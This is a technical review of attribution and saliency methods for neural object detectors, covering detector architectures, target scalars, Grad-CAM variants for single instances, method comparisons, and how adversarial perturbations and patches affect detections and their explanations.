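# Attribution methods for object detectors under adversarial perturbation

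## Object detectors, attribution maps and adversarial inputs

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a box around the object, a class label such as "dog", and a confidence score. An image classifier performs a simpler task, giving one label to the whole image with no location. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems rely on detectors.

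An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heat map, is an image-sized grid of numbers showing how much each region contributed to one chosen output. Engineers use these maps to look for the cause of a mistake. They are useful for detectors even though a detector's boxes already mark where the objects are, because the evidence for a detection can be wider or narrower than its box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from working detectors. The region that mattered for detecting a sink included the tap, which was outside the sink's box, and for a laptop much of the weight fell on the logo.

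Most attribution methods began with classifiers. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, a review of the detector methods, still describe that work as scarce by comparison, although their keyword search found 1,070 articles for 2022 and 3,680 for 2024. (Such a search counts any article that mentions both explainable AI and object detection, so the real literature is much smaller.)

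An adversarial input is an image altered to make a network's output wrong. An engineer may use an attribution map to find out why a detector missed a pedestrian, but if the image is adversarial, both the map and the mistake come from the altered input.

### One image through a detector

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector whose stages are easy to follow. Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat and a dog, scaled to 300 by 300 pixels. It first enters the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers taken from the image classifier VGG-16, without its classification layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer often has several hundred feature maps, one for each channel. The grids shrink as the image moves through the network.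 SSD makes its predictions from six layers, with grids ranging from 38 by 38 cells to a single cell, so that it can detect small objects on the fine grids and large ones on the coarse grids.

At every cell SSD has four or six default boxes of different shapes, fixed in advance. The total is

$$38^2 \cdot 4 + 19^2 \cdot 6 + 10^2 \cdot 6 + 5^2 \cdot 6 + 3^2 \cdot 4 + 1^2 \cdot 4 = 8{,}732$$

candidate boxes for one image. For each candidate the network computes a score for every class and four offsets that shift and stretch the default box to fit the object. With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, plus a "background" class, that makes 25 numbers per box and 218,300 for the image. Any of them could serve as the target scalar, the single number that an attribution map explains.

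SSD first drops candidate boxes with a confidence below 0.01, which removes most of them. It then removes duplicates, which arise because a large object, such as a dog that fills a quarter of the picture, is detected by many neighbouring boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box remaining. SSD keeps at most 200 detections after this step. That can still be too many to show clearly in a figure, and Liu and colleagues drew only boxes that scored above 0.6 in their illustrations.

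Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. This exceeds SSD's limit of 0.45, so its NMS would delete the lower-scoring box.

NMS matters for attribution because it either keeps or discards each candidate box. The gradient of a surviving box's score describes only that box, not why NMS discarded the others. A slight change to the image can also make NMS keep a neighbouring candidate instead, so the displayed box looks nearly the same but comes from different underlying values.

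### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

SSD is a one-stage detector that goes from feature maps to classes and boxes in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, another one-stage detector, which divides the image into a coarse 7-by-7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, for 98 in all, and one set of class probabilities that both boxes share. The final score multiplies the class probability by a box confidence, which the network learns to match to the box's IoU with the true object. A low score can therefore mean that the class is uncertain or that the box fits badly. *FCOS* (2019) uses no predefined boxes. Every location on its feature maps predicts class scores and the distances from that location to the four sides of the box, and NMS is the only post-processing.

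Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object, then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015) slides a small network over the backbone's feature maps and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes, or anchors, for whether they contain any object. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 leaves some 2,000 proposals, and at test time the top 300 go on to the second stage, which pools the features inside each proposal, classifies it and adjusts its box. The proposals' coordinates also depend on the image, but the joint training scheme that Ren and colleagues released ignores the derivative with respect to them. A gradient that omits this derivative misses part of how pixels affect the result, because pixels can also move the region from which the second stage pools features.

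Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced DETR, a detector that needs neither anchors nor NMS, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. A convolutional backbone reduces the image to a grid with 1/32 of its width and height. A transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from all positions, processes that grid together with a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query yields either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one query's output. A second box on the same object counts as an error, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) attributes this ability to the self-attention between queries. On COCO, a large benchmark of everyday scenes, DETR has 100 queries, according to the review *Object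 Detection with Transformers* (2023). COCO images contain seven labelled objects on average, so most queries yield "no object".

Detector families are not cleanly separated. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) group DETR with the one-stage detectors in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. YOLO26, a current model from the software company Ultralytics, has two output heads on the same trained network. The default head produces several boxes per object and relies on NMS. One setting switches to the other head, which produces a single box per object and skips NMS, so two attribution maps of YOLO26 may explain outputs from different heads.

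### Scoring a detector

The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision (AP) for each class, averaged over all classes. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled object exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, and only one detection can match each object. Suppose the test images contain two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" boxes with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, of which the first and last are correct. Precision is the fraction of boxes that are correct, counting down from the most confident. It is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the AP for dogs is the average of the two, (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. If the AP for cats is 0.57, the mAP over both classes is 0.70.

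The IoU threshold strongly affects mAP. On COCO, the 300-pixel SSD scored 41.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 23.2% when Liu and colleagues averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Reported drops in mAP under attack are comparable only if they are measured at the same thresholds.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM on a classifier

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" from 5.00 to 5.02, the gradient of that score for that pixel is 2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and back-propagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes the gradient for all of them in one backward pass.

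Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into an attribution map for a classifier. The score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ is a complicated function of the image $I$, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map's value at each pixel is the largest magnitude of $w$ across the three colour channels. $S_c$ is the raw class score rather than the network's output probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

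The approximation holds only near $I_0$, so the plain gradient map measures sensitivity to small changes. A pixel can be essential to a score and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off. The maps also tend to look noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

Grad-CAM, the most common alternative, moves the computation from pixels to feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, where activations correspond to things like object parts but still have a position in the image. Write $A^k$ for the feature map of channel $k$, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells and $y^c$ for the raw score of class $c$. The method first averages the gradient over each channel to get one weight per channel:

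$$\alpha_k^c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}\Big) \Big/ Z$$

It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations 4 and 3 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and a cell with activations 0 and 5 gets −1.0, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that without this step the maps sometimes spread beyond the target class. For VGG-16, the map is a 14 by 14 grid that software enlarges to the size of the image, so the smooth blobs in published figures have far less detail than they seem to. Averaging the gradient over each channel also discards where it was large, which matters when an image contains two dogs.

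Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a classification benchmark, by drawing boxes around the strongest region of each map. With the classifier VGG-16, the localisation error for the top predicted class was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient. These scores measure how well a map lands on the labelled object. A network that recognised sinks by their taps would therefore do badly even if its map showed exactly what the network relied on.

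In the formula, $y^c$ can be any number that the network computes by differentiable steps, so it can be one of SSD's 218,300 outputs as well as a classifier's score. Petsiuk and colleagues tried this on detectors, using the class probability of a single detection as the target, and judged the resulting gradient maps poor. They called the direct transfer of classifier methods infeasible, since a detection also has a location to explain and an altered image can produce quite different candidate boxes.

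### Adversarial perturbations and patches

An attacker who works on the whole image looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a small number to add to each pixel value, that makes the detector's error as large as possible. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, with image $x$, correct answer $y$, network parameters $\theta$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

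The constraint makes this a norm-bounded perturbation. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so with $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no colour value changes by more than 8, and people usually don't notice. Other attacks limit the overall size of the change (the $L_2$ norm) or the number of altered pixels ($L_0$). A published budget may not be the actual limit on the total change. Winter and colleagues found one attack that applies $\epsilon$ to each step of the search rather than to the total, and another that produces changes of 7 when set to 5.

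The usual way to find $\delta$ is to follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient is computed like the plain gradient map, with the loss in place of a class score. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute it directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, and often builds the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it will also work on the target. Winter and colleagues found that the attacks they tested transferred poorly to transformer detectors.

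An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to a small area, that an attacker optimises to change a detector's output. It can be printed on a sticker or a T-shirt. Some patches make a detector miss objects they do not overlap, because detectors use context. Patches are a useful test case for attribution methods because the cause of the error has a known location in the image.

An attack on a classifier makes it give a wrong label, but an attack on a detector can also hide an object, invent one, or move a box. Several published attacks work through the post-processing. Daedalus, for instance, invents objects by shrinking boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps them all. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed candidates above that of well-placed ones. A fall in mAP does not show which of these errors occurred, so Winter and colleagues add one score that merges all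 classes, to measure only whether the detector found the objects, and another that measures whether it labelled them correctly.

Attribution is harder when an attack hides an object than when it changes the object's class, because the detection to be explained is gone. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods then have no starting point, which slightly overstates the problem. Candidates below the detection threshold still have scores, but someone has to choose which one to explain.

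Selvaraju and colleagues listed robustness to adversarial images among the merits of Grad-CAM, based on tests with classifiers. Their claim concerned attacks on the prediction, whereas an explanation attack changes the map and leaves the prediction the same. For a detector, we therefore need to know whether an attribution map shows what produced a given detection, and whether it still does so when someone has altered the image.

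## Choosing which number of a detection to explain

A gradient method explains one number at a time, and a detection consists of several. The map for a dog's class score may look nothing like the map for the left edge of its box. Each possible target scalar answers a different question:

| Target scalar | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Class logit (the raw score) | Which pixels raised the evidence for "dog"? |
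| Class probability | Which pixels favoured "dog" over the other classes? |
| Objectness | Which pixels made the detector report any object here? |
| One box coordinate | Which pixels moved this side of the box? |
| Distance over the whole detection | Which pixels affected the score, position or size, in any combination? |

### Class scores and objectness

SSD and most classifiers turn logits $z_i$ into probabilities $y_i$ with the softmax function, $y_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related. For any input value $x$, their result amounts to

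$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The second term in the bracket is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore disappears from the probability map but can be bright in the logit map.

One argument for explaining probabilities rather than logits is that two networks with identical probabilities can have very different attribution maps for their logits. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a classifier. A small modification made all the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities and the Grad-CAM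 maps computed from them stayed the same, but the maps computed from logits were badly distorted.

The argument for logits is that probabilities saturate. With two classes, the formula reduces to $y_c(1-y_c)$ times the difference between the two logit gradients. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.0099 at 0.99, so the gradient nearly vanishes for the most confident predictions. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest logits for Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path of images. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse for classifiers, with class-activation methods doing better on probabilities and path methods on logits. Neither recommendation seems safe to apply to detectors without testing it there.

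The choice between probability and logit matters less for detectors that score each class separately with a sigmoid function instead of a softmax, such as RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with anchors, and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. The gradient of the probability $p$ is then $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. This factor is the same for every pixel, so the plain gradient maps of the probability and the logit have the same pattern and differ only in strength. Methods that average over several images can still give different patterns, because $p$ changes from image to image.

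In addition to class scores, YOLO detectors output an objectness score for whether a box contains any object. In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) applied Grad-CAM to both kinds of score in a small YOLOv3 model trained on road scenes. For a correctly detected person, the class map was strongest on people, including people other than the one detected. The objectness map was strong wherever there might be an object of any kind. Neither map stayed within the box, a problem that instance-specific activation maps are designed to solve.

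Because the displayed confidence is the product of objectness $o$ and class probability $p$, its gradient is $p\,\nabla o + o\,\nabla p$. If a box scores 0.27 because $o = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, the class gradient gets three times the weight of the objectness gradient. Separate maps for $o$ and $p$ are more useful for finding why such a score is low.

### Box coordinates and whole detections

As *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) explains, detectors usually predict a box as offsets from an anchor or proposal, not as image coordinates. For a default box with centre $d_x$ and width $d_w$, and network outputs $t_x$ and $t_w$, the left edge is

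$$x_{\min} = d_x + d_w t_x - \tfrac{1}{2} d_w e^{t_w}$$

Suppose the default box is 100 pixels wide and centred at 150, with $t_x = 0.1$ and $t_w = 0.2$, and without the constant scale factors that implementations often add. The final box is centred at 160 and 122 pixels wide, so its left edge is at 99. The gradient of that edge is 100 times the gradient of $t_x$ minus 61 times the gradient of $t_w$, so a map of either raw output alone would not explain the edge.

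*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) converts offsets to image coordinates before computing gradients. The open-source toolkit produces a class map and four coordinate maps for each detection. In one example, EfficientDet-D0, a compact one-stage detector, drew a box around a cat but left out its tail. A class map would have been little help with this error. The map for the bottom edge highlighted the end of the tail, which suggests that the tail influenced the edge but not enough to extend the box.

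A single target can also cover the whole detection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FFAM*, do this for detectors that find objects in three-dimensional laser scans. They write a detection as $d = [x, y, z, l, w, h, s, c]$, which lists the centre, length, width, height, confidence score and class. Their target is the distance to a detection $d_b$ with all values set to zero:

$$\ell = \lVert d - d_b \rVert_1 = |x| + |y| + \dots + |c|$$

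The gradient of $\ell$ adds up the gradients of the separate numbers, flipping the sign of the gradient for any number that is negative. Positions in metres can therefore outweigh a score that runs from 0 to 1, and the effects of a feature that raises $x$ and lowers $y$ by the same amount can cancel out. FFAM can also restrict the target to one attribute, which showed more clearly how the detector SECOND handles cars. Averaged over many cars, the map for height was strongest on the roof, while the maps for most other attributes were strongest at the car's four corners.

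### From a displayed box back to the network's output

Back-propagation has to start from an output of the network, but a user sees only the boxes that remain after thresholding and NMS. The software therefore has to record which candidate (an anchor in RetinaNet, an object query in RT-DETR) each final box came from. Kirchknopf and colleagues trace the NMS step backwards to find the class and objectness outputs for the displayed box. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) adapted a classifier method to RetinaNet and RT-DETR by changing only the target, which became the class logit of the most confident candidate.

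NMS has no useful gradient. Its result depends on the order of the scores and on whether overlaps exceed a limit, so a slight change to a score usually has no effect but occasionally flips a decision. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flips. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes this as an obstacle to training. One option is to pass gradients back only to the surviving boxes, but this loses information about the rest. For example, if NMS deletes every box on an object, no gradient remains to show how their scores might rise.

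Gwon and Howell (2023) tried two starting points in *ODSmoothGrad*. Their first version started from the logit and box values of each high-scoring RetinaNet anchor and gave five maps per detection. It stayed close to the original gradient method but worked only for RetinaNet. The second version started from the final outputs of Detectron2, a widely used detection library, so the same code also worked for Faster R-CNN. They preferred the second version's maps, which were clearer. But the second version also averaged over noisy copies of the image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

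A missed object has no final box to trace, so Padmanabhan and colleagues take the candidate box closest to the labelled object and explain its score for the correct class. EfficientDet-D0 missed a motorcycle whose nearest candidate scored 0.13 for "motorcycle", below the threshold of 0.5. The map still highlighted the fuel tank and the right throttle, so the detector had responded to the motorcycle, but too weakly. In another image, it missed a couch with a cat lying on it, and the nearest candidate scored 0.31.

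This procedure needs a label that gives the missing object's location. The box nearest that location may not be the one with the highest score for the class, and the two boxes can have different attribution maps. The procedure also doesn't explain a miss caused by non-maximum suppression (NMS), where a high-scoring candidate was removed because it overlapped a box with a higher score. Masking methods such as the one by Petsiuk and colleagues need no gradient and can start from a box that the user supplies.

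### Computing the map

The plain gradient map of the chosen target is noisy and misses features whose effect on the target has levelled off. Detector studies mostly use three modifications of it developed for classifiers.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the signal travels back through ReLU units. If $f_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_i^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the method passes on

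$$R_i^l = \mathbb{1}[f_i^l > 0]\cdot \mathbb{1}[R_i^{l+1} > 0]\cdot R_i^{l+1}$$

where each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary back-propagation applies only the first condition. If an active unit receives a signal of −3, the ordinary gradient passes on −3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. This produces cleaner maps by discarding much of the evidence against the target.

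Guided backpropagation tends to keep features that increase the chosen output and drop those that decrease it. This is easy to interpret for a class score but harder for a box's horizontal coordinates, which increase to the right. The method tends to keep features that push an edge to the right, which enlarges the box if it is the right edge and shrinks it if it is the left. The maps for the two edges therefore show different kinds of evidence.

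Integrated gradients deals with features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

They illustrate the problem with a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input raised the output from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per map. *SAM-Sode* (2026) applies it to a detector's confidence in individual boxes around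 tiny bacteria.

The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. A black image has a class score close to zero, so the map divides nearly the whole score among the pixels. A box coordinate has no such neutral value, because a candidate has a left edge even when the image is black. If that edge is at 104 in the black image and at 99 in the photograph, the attributions add up to −5 pixels. They explain the shift from 104 to 99, but not why the edge is near 100. A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, so a black dog's coat can't appear in the map however much the detector relied on it.

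Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for the source of the noise. They found that a classifier's gradient for a single pixel fluctuates sharply under changes too small to see, and proposed averaging the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ can be any gradient-based map, so SmoothGrad can be combined with the other two methods. Judging the maps by eye, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

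On a detector, the noise changes the detections as well as the gradients. Gwon and Howell used 20 noisy copies of the image and treated two boxes as the same object if their IoU reached 0.7. If NMS keeps a different anchor in some of the copies, the average mixes gradients of different outputs. Following one anchor through all the copies would avoid this in RetinaNet, but not in Faster R-CNN, where the proposals move with the noise.

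Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a relevance of 1 to the target output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed. Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, found that on SSD this gave almost the same map for "dog" and "cat", so they subtract the average relevance for the other classes. A unit with a relevance of 0.30 for "dog" and an average of 0.28 for the other classes keeps only 0.02. The softmax gradient makes a similar subtraction, but weights the classes by probability. For box offsets, the method follows positive contributions if the offset is positive and negative ones if it is negative, so unlike guided backpropagation it is not limited to one sign. The rules are specific to SSD's layers, so another detector needs its own version.

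### How the methods compared on detectors

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on SSD512, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0. Their deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the attribution map ranks highest, and tracks the detector's output. A good map makes the output drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

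They tracked seven effects, including the class probability, the IoU with the original box and the movement of the box in pixels. They measured each in two settings. In the single-box setting, they followed the original candidate through all the altered images, whatever its score. In the realistic setting, they searched the final detections for a box of the same class with an IoU above 0.9, and set the class probability to zero if they found none. Measuring seven effects in two settings, under both deletion and insertion, gives 28 measures.

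The overall comparison uses the eight measures that track class probability or IoU, and ranks the four methods from 1 to 4 on each. Adding up the eight ranks gives these totals, where 8 would be the best possible result and 32 the worst:

| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 16 | 12 | 13 |
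| Integrated gradients | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 14 | 17 | 21 |

The published ranks appear to contain two errors. One rank for integrated gradients on SSD512 is printed as 7, but there are only four methods, so this report treats it as 4. The paper also lists plain guided backpropagation first on Faster R-CNN, although the smoothed version has the lowest total and should be first by the paper's own rule.

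SmoothGrad improved both methods on every detector, and plain integrated gradients always came last. The best method also depended on the target scalar. For deletion in the single-box setting, smoothed guided backpropagation ranked first on all three detectors when the target was the class, but the unsmoothed version ranked first on EfficientDet-D0 and Faster R-CNN when the target was the box coordinates. These are only ranks, and Padmanabhan and colleagues note that all four methods performed similarly across the detectors overall. I would put little weight on a difference of two or three points.

 

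On EfficientDet-D0 with guided backpropagation, a map that merged the class and coordinate maps explained the class better than the class map alone when the test tracked class probability. On Faster R-CNN, the coordinate maps explained even the box poorly, and many showed a checkerboard pattern.

A user study with 52 participants gave broadly similar results. Each participant compared seven pairs of maps, rating one map against the other on a five-point scale. The two maps in a pair explained the same detection, and the detections came from 50 COCO images. Participants preferred smoothed guided backpropagation for SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, and smoothed integrated gradients for Faster R-CNN. The 364 answers covered three detectors and six pairs of methods, so each comparison rests on about 20 answers. The instructions asked how understandable and meaningful the maps were, so a tidy map could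 be rated higher even if it misrepresented the detector. This is a particular concern for guided backpropagation, which produces clean maps by design. Randomisation tests check whether those maps depend on what the network has learned.

Participants also chose among four ways to show the maps of all detections in one picture. Polygons drawn around the important pixels received 89 of 156 votes. Another 18 votes went to "none of the methods", mostly for images with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones.

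To test their coordinate maps, Gwon and Howell instead divided each object's labelled outline into thirds and measured how much of each edge's map fell on the matching third, such as the left third for the left edge. They found substantial overlap for both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, but included only detections with a score above 0.9. This is a localisation score, and it is based on the assumption that a detector uses the left part of an object to place its left edge. Padmanabhan and colleagues saw such a correspondence in an SSD with a VGG16 backbone, where the maps for the top and bottom edges highlighted the upper and lower halves of the object, but they did not see it with other backbones.

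### Comparing the maps of weak and confident detections

Before displaying a map, software usually rescales it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose two maps both have a minimum of 0, but the map of a confident detection peaks at 8 and the map of a doubtful one peaks at 0.4. Rescaling them separately makes both peak at 1, in the same bright red, whereas rescaling them together gives peaks of 1 and 0.05.

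Kirchknopf and colleagues show the effect on a street scene in which their YOLO model misclassified a red poster with a white block of text as a truck. When they rescaled the objectness and class maps separately, both looked strong, as if the detector had been confident. When they rescaled the maps jointly over a whole set of images, both became much fainter, matching the detector's actual uncertainty. They also describe an intermediate option, which rescales all the maps from one image together. Separate rescaling shows the most detail within a map, but only joint rescaling allows comparisons of strength between maps, including maps of the same detection before and after an attack.

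The strength of an attribution map does not measure the detector's confidence. If the target is a sigmoid probability $p$, its gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a detection at 0.6 and 0.0099 for one at 0.99. With equal logit gradients, the map of the less certain detection would be about 24 times as strong.

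## Class-activation maps for a single detected object

On a detector, plain Grad-CAM produces a class-specific map. If a photograph contains three boats and the target scalar is one boat's score, the map tends to highlight all three. Several research groups have modified Grad-CAM to produce instance-specific maps, and some of their formulas are nearly identical.

### Why Grad-CAM highlights every boat

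Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel and uses the average as the weight for every cell in that channel. In many classifiers this loses nothing, because the last step averages each feature map over the whole image and adds up the averages with one learned weight per channel, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel. A detector computes each box's score mostly from the features at one location, so the gradient is large there and small or zero elsewhere, and averaging discards this difference.

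Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradient over all cells, so it can produce the same map for two different objects. For example, a channel might have two cells, each containing a boat and each with an activation of 2. The right boat's score depends only on the right cell, so its gradient is (0, 1). The average is 0.5 and the Grad-CAM map is 0.5 × (2, 2) = (1, 1), which highlights both boats equally. The left boat's score has the gradient (1, 0), which gives the same average and the same map. Multiplying each activation by the gradient of its own cell instead gives (0, 2) for the right boat and (2, 0) for the left.

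In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) used Grad-CAM to explain YOLOv2's detection of the right-most of three boats, and it highlighted all three. Two objects rarely get exactly the same map, because there are hundreds of channels and a sailing boat activates different ones from a rowing boat, but boats that look alike activate the same channels, so their maps are hard to tell apart.

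### Multiplying cell by cell

Saha and colleagues' remedy, DetGrad-CAM, leaves out the averaging. With $y$ for the target scalar of one detection, the map is

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If $y$ were a weighted sum of the activations, the values inside the ReLU would add up to exactly $y$. In the boat example, $y$ is 0 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 2, and the map (0, 2) also adds up to 2. In a real detector, the later layers are not linear, so the products only approximate each cell's contribution.

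Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, use the same product in FullGrad-CAM. They wanted to compare the maps with the eye movements of people searching driving scenes for vehicles. They therefore rescaled the map of each detection and added up the maps of all the detections in the image:

$$L = \sum_m \mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial A^k}\circ A^k\Big)\Big)$$

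Here $m$ indexes the detections, $\mu$ rescales a map to the range 0 to 1, and $\circ$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. For a single detection, FullGrad-CAM is a rescaled DetGrad-CAM. The variant FullGrad-CAM++ sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. If two channels contribute 3 and −2 at some cell, FullGrad-CAM gives that cell 1 and FullGrad-CAM++ gives it 3, so evidence against the detection no longer cancels evidence for it.

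Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, add one operation, a local smoothing $\Phi$ of the gradient:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

$\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur whose size depends on the size of the detected object. Without it, ODAM and DetGrad-CAM have the same formula, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out the similarity to their own method in a footnote. Zhao and Chan describe the maps of Saha and colleagues as category-specific, and present ODAM as the first successful use of a detector's gradients to explain single instances. That seems unfair to DetGrad-CAM, since Saha and colleagues define $y$ as the confidence of an object in one particular box. ODAM adds the smoothing, separate maps for each box coordinate, and much more testing.

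Smoothing reduces noise but moves some weight onto neighbouring cells. If $\Phi$ turns the right boat's gradient from (0, 1) into (0.2, 0.8), the map becomes (0.4, 1.6), and the left boat gets a fifth of the total. But some smoothing seems necessary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested unsmoothed FullGrad-CAM on COCO with their own versions of deletion and insertion, where higher scores are better on both. For one randomly chosen object per image, it scored 0.407 on deletion and 0.005 on insertion, well below plain Grad-CAM's 0.647 and 0.129. They then fitted the smoothing and the relative weights of positive and negative values to the human eye movements, while keeping the cell-by-cell product. The scores rose to 0.679 and 0.160. The unsmoothed product may pick out the right object but mark so little of it that adding the marked pixels to a blank image does not restore the detection.

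ODAM also explains box edges, by using a box coordinate as $y$. On FCOS, a feature with a positive gradient always enlarges the box, which avoids a difficulty with signs that other detectors have. Ten people ranked four versions of the edge maps. On average, they ranked the map of features that enlarge the box best (2.06) and the map of features that shrink it worst (3.01). In one image where the detector misplaced the right edge of a surfboard, the map for that edge highlighted a leg and the sea horizon.

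### Space maps and Gaussian masks

Other methods keep Grad-CAM's average weight and add a separate factor for location. Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, builds on an earlier method called SSGrad-CAM, which multiplies each weighted channel by a "space map" $S^k$:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k (w_k A^k)\circ S^k\Big), \qquad S^k = \frac{|\partial y/\partial A^k|}{\max|\partial y/\partial A^k|}$$

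Here $w_k$ is the average gradient of channel $k$. For the right boat, $w$ is 0.5 and the space map is (0, 1), so the result is (0, 1). After rescaling, this is identical to the DetGrad-CAM map.

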